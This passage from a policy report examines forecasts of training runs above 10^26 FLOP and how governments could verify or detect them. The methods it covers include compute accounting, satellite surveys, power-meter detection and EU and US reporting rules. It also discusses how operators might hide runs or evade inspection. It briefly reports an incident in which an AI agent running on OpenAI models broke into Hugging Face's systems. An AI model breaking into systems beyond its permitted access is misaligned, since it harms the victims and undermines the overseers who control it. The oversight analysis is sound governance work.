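where T is the year's training compute and s is the share that goes into the largest run. Their notable models from 2023 add up to 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that total grows 4.1 times a year, with a one-off cut of a quarter in 2027 for the lower training share, and s stays at 16%. The formula then gives about 8, 17, 24 and 33 new runs above 10^26 FLOP in the years 2025 to 2028. They add up to about 83, against 81 in the full forecast.

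The close match indicates that the forecast starts from the compute of known models, although the method appears to start from the world's chips. Any training compute missing from Epoch AI's 2023 data is therefore also missing from the forecast's later years.

The formula also makes it easy to change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption for 2028 | New runs above 10^26 FLOP that year |
|---|---|
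| Baseline (largest run 16% of training compute) | 33 |
| Half the training compute | 29 |
| Twice the training compute | 38 |
| Largest run 50% of training compute | 13 |
| Largest run 5% of training compute | 82 |

Doubling the total compute adds only about five runs, because the largest run also doubles and most of the extra compute goes into making runs bigger. In the earlier example, doubling the compute doubled the number of runs because the range of run sizes stayed fixed. The largest run's share of compute has a far greater effect, changing the count about sixfold within the range that Kumar and Manning allowed. They had only a handful of past years of data to estimate that share.

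Their own tests also show that total compute has a weak effect on the count. Raising growth from 4.1 to about 4.9 times a year more than doubles the compute available in 2028, but lifts that year's median count for 10^26 only from 81 to 101. Using GATE's training shares gives a median of 105. The paper prints identical figures for GATE's shares and for a modest shift of compute towards smaller models, so one of the two tables must be wrong. The figures probably belong to GATE's shares, because they double the count for 2024, which a shift towards smaller models would not do.

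The two forecasts differ on what happens if the largest runs stop growing. In Epoch AI's model, a smaller largest run makes the other models smaller too, so fewer of them exceed 10^26 FLOP. In Kumar and Manning's, developers still have to use the same total compute on released models, so they train more of them. If the largest run of 2026 were no bigger than Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the simplified formula would give 31 new runs above 10^26 that year instead of 17. Anthropic's account of its own work fits Epoch AI's model better. Jared Kaplan's article describes compute going into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, none of which has to produce more large models.

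### What the evidence from 2026 can test

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP did well over the short period that anyone can check. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, which implies about 34 by the middle of 2025. Epoch AI had found 33 by then. This was an easy test, though, because about 30 of those models were already public when the forecast came out.

Public evidence suggests that four models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than the two forecasts' medians of 24 and 30. Outsiders have good reason to place Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 above the threshold, and a speculative estimate puts Claude Opus 4 there. Grok 4 probably exceeds it too, since Epoch AI thinks it cost $500 million, which would buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at ordinary rental prices. But the published list ends in mid-2025, and developers have disclosed little since, so most of the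 shortfall could be models whose compute no outsider has estimated.

Anthropic's disclosure is more useful for judging the forecasts, whose medians require 17 to 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 alone. Anthropic is one of the few companies with enough chips to release several such models in a year, but it said that most of its Claude models from 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. This makes the lower half of each forecast's range more likely, including the 10 models in Epoch AI's conservative scenario. It doesn't refute either forecast, because Anthropic's rivals may train less efficiently and use more compute.

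### Compute that known models do not explain

Subtracting the training compute of known models from the capacity of the world's chips leaves a large residual. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives compute figures for 25 of them. Only two exceed 10^26 FLOP, so the 25 add up to no more than 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, even if the other 23 are all just below that threshold. Five million H100-equivalents, fewer than chip makers had sold by the end of 2024, could perform 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 35% utilisation. The 25 models would account for at most about 5% of that, although developers trained them over more than one year.

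Final training runs probably get much less than 40% of total compute, so a large part of the other 95% did not necessarily go into unreported runs. If final runs had received 40% of what 15 million H100-equivalents can do in a year, and the largest had taken 16% of that, it would have used about 10^28 FLOP, 22 times as much as Grok-3. There is no sign of such a run in 2025.

Much of the world's AI hardware doesn't belong to the leading developers or isn't available to them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI. The medians for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation by then. Google says about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of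 its Gemini models. According to outside estimates for mid-2025, Meta used about half of its own for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Smaller developers, companies that serve freely available models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics use some of the rest.

### How developers divide their compute

An AI company's final training run takes only a small part of its budget. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, which together with the $3 billion for training made $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

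It then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. These costs totaled about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending and 7% of all compute spending. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The result is approximate. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share of final runs falls to 8% of R&D. GPT-4.5 probably makes up most of the $480 million, and its cost could be anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, based on the low and high figures for its cluster, rental price and training time. The spending reports also came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections.

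Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses these figures to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, it would be about 12%.

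For larger companies, newer figures show how much compute goes to serving users but don't separate final training runs from experiments. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

| Company and period | R&D share of compute spending | Final runs as a share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Unknown |
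| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | Unknown |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | 22.6% (October 2024 to September 2025) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 12.3% (July 2024 to June 2025) |

The most recent row uses figures from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion (66%) for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. By the same method, the R&D share a year earlier was at least 52%. The share seems to have risen at Anthropic while falling at OpenAI, so a regulator can't apply one ratio to the whole industry.

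Readers of company accounts can also overestimate compute spending if they treat all R&D spending as compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* reports R&D costs of about $19 billion for 2025, more than the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on all cloud compute. Much of that $19 billion must have gone to other things, such as salaries.

Chips are also busier during final runs than during experiments, since researchers' chips often sit idle between tests or after a failed job. If OpenAI's final runs had 35% utilisation and the rest of its R&D had 15%, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 20% of the operations.

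### Why a large residual is not evidence of hidden runs

These shares explain most of the gap between the compute the world's chips can supply and the compute used to train known models. If the five leading developers use 38% of the operating stock, and each devotes 7% of its compute to final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, their final runs account for less than 3% of the total. For 16 million H100-equivalents over a full year, that is about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median assumptions imply about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP for all released models in 2025. The two figures are reasonably close, especially since the stock was much smaller for most of that year. Known models would therefore be expected to leave 95% or more of the compute unexplained even if nobody were hiding anything.

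The residual includes unreported runs, such as abandoned attempts and unreleased models, but its size is weak evidence of how many there are. OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024, excluding the final training runs of released models, cost about $4.5 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, that would have paid for 28 runs of 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation, or 12 at 15%. As of October 2024, Epoch AI knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This does not show that OpenAI had a dozen secret runs of this size, because ordinary experiments and synthetic data generation could easily have used the same chips.

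A single hidden run would be hard to notice even in one company's accounts. At the same price and 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million, or 3% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The uncertainty about GPT-4.5's cost alone is several times that amount. The amount allocated in the estimate to Anthropic's free users in the first half of 2026 could have paid for four such runs.

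The developers of most concern may leave an even smaller residual. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can copy methods that already work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax used a higher share of its compute on final runs, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. A secret project that copied published methods might need little compute beyond the final run, so a regulator looking for unusually high research compute could miss it.

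A company's spending is better evidence when its whole budget is small. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that would buy about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. At $1.50, the low end of Denain and Wu's price range, it would buy 1.2 × 10^26. MiniMax could have trained at most one model above 10^26 FLOP on that budget, and only by giving up nearly all its other research. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would raise the limit somewhat. This estimate also assumes that the accounts include every chip the company used, and a developer hiding a run would have good reason to leave some out.

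## Power measurements, satellite images and inspection

Even if a company leaves chips out of its accounts, outsiders can observe some of the buildings, cooling and electricity the chips need. Satellite images and building permits show where the largest data centres are and roughly how much power they can use. To learn what the chips are doing, outsiders need meters or inspectors on site, which requires the owner's permission.

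### How surveys find and size data centres

Epoch AI starts its survey with news reports, company announcements and other databases, then looks for each site in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs a local air-quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators and the power of each.

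Cooling equipment is a good guide to power because nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then they calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power, the power available to the computing hardware alone, from its cooling capacity, with an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies. For a Google building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling from seven cooling towers, close to the 212 MW or so implied by the water flow in a permit. Most sites can't be checked this way. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a site that it puts at 100 MW probably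 has between 71 and 140 MW. Larger mistakes happen when the researchers misidentify the equipment. Their model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered an estimated 46% (90% interval 30–79%) of the AI compute in operation worldwide, more than twice the share covered in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The survey could therefore be missing 21% to 70% of the world's AI compute.

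Most of those omissions arise because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from above. For example, a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Other teams may struggle to repeat the work because Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

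### From megawatts to operations

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 MW and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis second. But Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, because some chips do much more computation per watt than others. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for five sites, dated August 2026 for Colossus 2 and October or November for the rest.

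| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Lake Mariner | 210 | 293,000 | 0.72 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site in the last row at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Applying the Colossus 2 ratio would give 200,000, because it doesn't account for the site's less efficient Huawei Ascend chips. The mix of chips can be uncertain even when a site's power is well established. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the researchers revised the mix at another Huawei site, Wuhu, on 6 November. Its estimated compute fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the power figure hardly changed.

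Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the figure of 1.11 million H100-equivalents, mostly from images, company disclosures and the cooling model. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 35% utilisation, 100 days of work on the whole site would come to

1.11 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP

That total is 33 times the threshold in the American states and about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the total. If the power estimate alone were off by a factor of 1.4, the total could be from 2.4 to 4.7 × 10^27.

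Older figures for the same site are higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Combining that forecast with the later estimate of 946 MW implies about 0.68 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The FLOP figure is roughly a quarter too high.

All of these numbers measure what the site could do. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and no public source shows how they divide it. In those 100 days the site could have trained one enormous model, trained 33 models just above 10^26 FLOP, or only answered users' questions, and satellite images would have shown much the same buildings and fans in each case. A site also may not work as one machine, because Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre,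 whether or not a network joins them.

### Compute accounting

An inspector with access to the site can go further and account for how its chips' time is used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check its accuracy, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

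Take an imaginary data centre with 100,000 H100s over 90 days, or 2,160 hours. Inspectors can establish the total by counting the chips.

| Item | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 × 2,160) | 216 |
| Serving users | 130 |
| One declared training run | 50 |
| Experiments | 12 |
| Repairs and idle time | 8 |
| Unexplained | 16 |

At 50% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours, so the unexplained 16 million are too few for one. They are enough for two runs just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, at about 5.6 million hours each. The same accounts can therefore rule out an unreported run under one law but not under another.

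The inspector also has to add up the unexplained chip-hours from one quarter to the next. If a site leaves 16 million unexplained every quarter, the total reaches 64 million by the end of the year, which is enough for a 10^26 FLOP run spread over twelve months. Four similar sites training the same model could reach that total in one quarter.

The conclusion also depends on the declarations being true. If serving users took 89 million hours rather than the declared 130 million, the unexplained time would rise to 57 million hours, just enough for a run of 10^26. Inspectors would want to test the largest entries in particular, which they can do by repeating a small part of the declared work.

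For training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. An inspector picks one at random, repeats the training that followed with the same code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. For work done for users, the inspector can run recorded requests through the declared model and compare the answers. If a fraction f of the declared blocks of work never took place and the inspector tests n blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one false block is

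1 − (1 − f)^n

In the example, 41 million of the 130 million declared chip-hours are false, so f is about 0.32 and ten tests have a 98% chance of finding a false block. If each block lasts 10,000 chip-hours, the ten tests use less than 0.1% of the site's time. Smaller falsehoods are harder to catch. If 5% of the blocks were false, ten tests would have only a 40% chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 60 tests to have a 95% chance. That 5% would still be 6.5 million chip-hours, enough for a training run above the EU's threshold.

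Repeating the work is harder than the formula suggests. Calculations spread over many chips don't always give the same answer twice, so the inspector has to decide how much difference to allow. Genuine work may also have taken less time than the operator claims. If the declared training run reached 45% utilisation rather than the stated 35%, it needed only 39 million hours instead of 50 million, which leaves another 11 million unexplained. The inspector also needs the developer's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the tests in a data centre that both sides trust, but acknowledge that this would be difficult between rival states.

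Because every operation uses energy, an electricity meter can put some limit on how much computing could be hidden. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that total energy alone sets only a weak limit, because the energy used per operation varies too much. The limit became far tighter when they assumed that the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, so metering looks more useful alongside the checks above than in place of them.

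### Recognising training by its rhythm

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a data centre is doing. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange results before starting the next step. The cycle takes about a second, and power use drops by around 30% during the exchange. When a data centre serves users, requests arrive and finish at different moments, so its power use doesn't rise and fall in this regular cycle.

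Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this repeating pattern. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute power readings. For the main test, they compared 200 simulated readings from a data centre dominated by one training run with 200 from one that served users. Both also ran smaller training jobs in the background.

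The beat drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. A test that looks for one fixed frequency works well if the beat is steady, detecting 98% of runs, but with moderate drift it detected only 23%. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as it moves:

- The program cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
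- In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical level in that frame.
- It searches for the path from frame to frame that stays on strong oscillations without jumping far between frequencies.

The score of a path is

V = (total strength along the path − total steps between frequencies) ÷ number of frames

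where strength is on a logarithmic scale. If the best path scores above a set level, the program reports training. The researchers chose the level that only 1% of the readings without a dominant training run would exceed. At that false-alarm rate, the program detected at least 96% of runs whose operator made no attempt to hide them, even with the largest drift tested.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading averaged a full second, because the highs and lows then largely cancel out. Monthly electricity bills, or even readings every few seconds, would not help.

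With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. A verifier would therefore have to combine many windows before accusing anyone. In the researchers' simulations, a test over a whole day could cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. Disguising a training run makes it harder to detect, although it can also raise the operator's costs.

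These results are promising but rest on simulated data. The researchers based the training part of their simulation on a published model whose parameters come from measurements, but they built their own model of serving users and have not checked it against a real facility. Bulk testing of models and other repetitive computing may produce a similar beat and cause false alarms.

The method also doesn't measure the size of a run. A small, permitted training job could trigger it just as a forbidden one would, so the inspector would still need compute accounting to judge whether the run crossed a threshold. It is also unclear how well one meter would work at a very large site. The program detected runs that made up only a fifth of the load, but a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation would occupy only about 3% of Colossus 2. A verifier might need a meter for each building or row of machines.

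### What inspectors could use now

Of the methods described here, only satellite surveys are in regular use on real data centres. Most of the others need cooperation between governments that does not yet exist, equipment that nobody has finished building, or both.

| Method | What it could show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Location and power of large sites | In use on real sites |
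| Visits to count chips | Chip time available at a declared site | Feasible now, given access |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Whether that chip is training | Tested on real hardware |
| Power meter for a whole facility | Whether a large training run is under way | Simulated |
| Re-running declared work | Whether declarations are true | Needs a trusted data centre |
| Record of network traffic | Whether declarations match the data sent and received | Proposed |
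| Security processor sealed in with the chip | Operations used to train a model | Proposed |

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspections would need political agreement but no new technology.

Tests on real hardware have mostly involved single chips. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a processor's power cables and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. The probe sat beside the chip and recorded changes about a million times faster than a typical facility meter, so the result may not hold for a whole building. Kimpson and colleagues planned to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but did not yet have the equipment.

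*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check operators' declarations without reading their data. A verifier would record the time and a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice nobody can alter the data without changing the code. If the verifier later asked for proof, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic.

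A more ambitious plan is to put the verifier's equipment next to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small processor that shares a sealed case with an AI chip and can read all the data and instructions passing in and out. The processor could certify that a model took less than a given number of operations to train without revealing the exact figure. Opening the case would erase the secret key that makes the processor's certificates trustworthy. These certificates would give regulators almost exactly the information they need to apply compute thresholds. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and the design must withstand tampering by states.

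Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what chips can do instead of watching them. Chips training a model together exchange large amounts of data, but answering questions in text requires sending very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of chips (128, for example) but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run.

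*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should combine several independent methods, so that the system still works if one fails. It lists six: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. It warns that operators could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done, and that many of the devices did not exist or had not been seriously tested. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready because they have precedents in other fields. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists verifying computing workloads and chip locations as unsolved problems.

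### Sites that nobody has declared

Compute accounting covers only the data centres on the inspectors' list. If inspectors account for every chip-hour at ten declared sites, their findings still won't show whether an eleventh exists. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones.

A site need not be especially small to stay off the list. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation needs about 37,000 H100-equivalents. These would draw 31 MW at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or 78 MW with the Chinese site's less efficient chips. Both figures are below the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch AI normally starts to include American sites. A 10^25 FLOP run of the same length would draw about 3 MW on the more efficient chips.

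A training run of a given size also needs less power each year. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. These trends imply that the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year, which reduces the power needed for such a run by around 30% a year. A survey that kept its 100 MW limit would therefore miss larger and larger runs.

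For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can start counting at those companies. Buildings are a less reliable guide because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Eight sites with 5,000 H100s each would have enough chips for the 90-day run, if slow connections between them did not delay training too much.

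Sales totals are too coarse to reveal a single hidden run, so inspectors would need a register that records each chip's movement from the factory to its data centre. Cameras could confirm that the chips stayed there. Alternatively, a chip could prove its approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The register would still have to account for the millions of chips already sold. Until it did, inspectors looking for a hidden site would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and on people who had worked there. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

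## What developers must report to governments

Searching for undeclared sites is slow and uncertain, but developers keep logs of their large runs, and a law can require them to report the compute totals, as EU law does. California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which developers must report, but their reports mostly cover safety procedures and risks.

### Notifying the European Commission

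A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or within two weeks of knowing that it will, whichever is earlier. Developers nearly always know this in advance for a big run because they have to reserve the chips, so the notification could be due before training starts. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 26,000 H100s at 50% utilisation passes 10^25 FLOP after about nine days, so if the two weeks began only then, the Commission might not be notified until day 23.

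The developer must attach supporting information, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act. The Commission should therefore receive a compute figure, which the developer can calculate by whichever method it prefers.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models don't have to notify anyone, but they must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, that documentation includes training compute and energy use. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement unless their model is in the systemic-risk class.

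Governments could use the energy figure to check the compute figure. At the efficiency of Colossus 2 and 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 68 gigawatt-hours. But the European Commission allows a developer that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from compute, in which case the two figures will agree even if both are wrong.

The number of notifications would also differ from the number of releases, because the Commission treats all versions that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the developer sells them under different names. Outsiders often can't tell which releases come from the same run. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published the required summary of training data for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol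 on Luna, one summary might be enough for both.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. Nearly all of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists as above 10^25 FLOP, including Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, came out before the 2025 date. Unless their developers have reported them early, the Commission's records may lack some of the largest training runs that outsiders already know about.

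The public has seen none of these records. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission seems to have published neither the list nor a count of notifications. Even a list of names alone would be useful, because it could serve as the second list in a capture-recapture estimate.

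### Designation and the first information requests

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, test results and reach in the European market. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by alerting the AI Office, if a simple majority of its members agree. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. A developer can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months, but it needs new reasons.

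This power works well for small models that stay below the threshold because they learned from a much larger model. It is less useful for finding unknown models, because the panel can only assess models it knows about.

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

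The Act does not explicitly say that the Commission can fine a developer for failing to notify. The Future of Life Institute argues that the Commission probably can, because the Act allows fines for infringing its "relevant provisions" and nothing limits that phrase to the main duties on documentation and risk. This seems the natural reading, though no court has confirmed it.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets, one of which concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks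 with the office.

Neither set, as described, covered training compute. The office could ask for it, since developers have to document it. It may have had more pressing concerns a month after an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The office is also short of staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

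The Commission's powers over models are also too limited for compute accounting. Mondaq mentions visits to a company's premises only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not for the models inside them. So the Commission can ask a developer how many chip-hours a run took, but it seems to have no clear right to enter the data centre and count the chips.

### Models that stay inside the company

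The hardest legal question in the EU is whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses but never releases. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in the online journal Lawfare on 16 September, Andrš (2026) argues that it may, and that companies can't assume they are exempt. The article followed OpenAI's report that a research model available only inside the company had played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

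The difficulty comes from Article 2 of the Act. For AI systems, it covers both "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this wording, so the July 2026 amendments did not resolve the difficulty.

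In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply even if nobody outside the company has used the model. Employees usually use a model through a tool, such as a coding assistant, and that tool is an AI system. A company that makes the tool available to its staff in the EU arguably puts the system into service there. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, a developer's model counts as placed on the market once the developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

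The same recital also supports the contrary reading, because it exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that don't affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A recital is also not itself a rule, though it can help a court interpret an article.

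Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would be odd, since the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not the general-purpose models most likely to pose systemic risk. This is a good argument about what the law should do, but it is less persuasive as a reading of the current text, because the recital's exemption describes purely internal use rather directly.

The European Commission says that internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market "at least" if the model is essential to a product or service sold in the EU or affects the rights of people there. An unreleased model that runs part of a paid service is therefore covered. A model that only helps researchers in California design its successor probably isn't, unless the Commission decides that such help is essential to the later product. It is least clear whether the rule covers an unreleased model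 that writes training data for a model on sale, which is perhaps the most common case.

Because of this uncertainty, a company's lawyers may conclude in good faith that a model is exempt. The company then won't notify the Commission, which may never find out that there was anything to dispute. The problem is smaller for models that a company intends to release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, but under the current rules the Commission would expect to be notified of such a model during training.

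An accident can also reveal an internal model, as the Hugging Face incident did. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. Even when such an incident is reported, the regulator learns about the model too late.

### The American federal rule that lapsed

For a short time, the United States required developers to report large training runs whether or not they released the resulting models. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster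 had to report its location and total computing power.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would require developers to meet these duties through quarterly reports. The bureau had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Congress was still debating a federal law in late 2026.

Under the order, the government would have known that a run above 10^26 operations existed, whether or not the developer released the model. It could also have compared the declared runs with the order's cluster reports, as compute accounting requires. But the order only required companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A cluster a quarter of that size can complete a 10^26 run in 90 days at 50% utilisation, so a company hiding such a run could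 have owned all the chips it needed without having to report them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run meant to pass 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell the state when it starts.

What it has to file depends on its revenue, as the text reproduced by AGORA shows:

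| Duty under SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Other frontier developers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Public |
| Report with each newly deployed model | Yes, with risk assessments | Yes, basic facts only | Public |
| Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | No | State office only |
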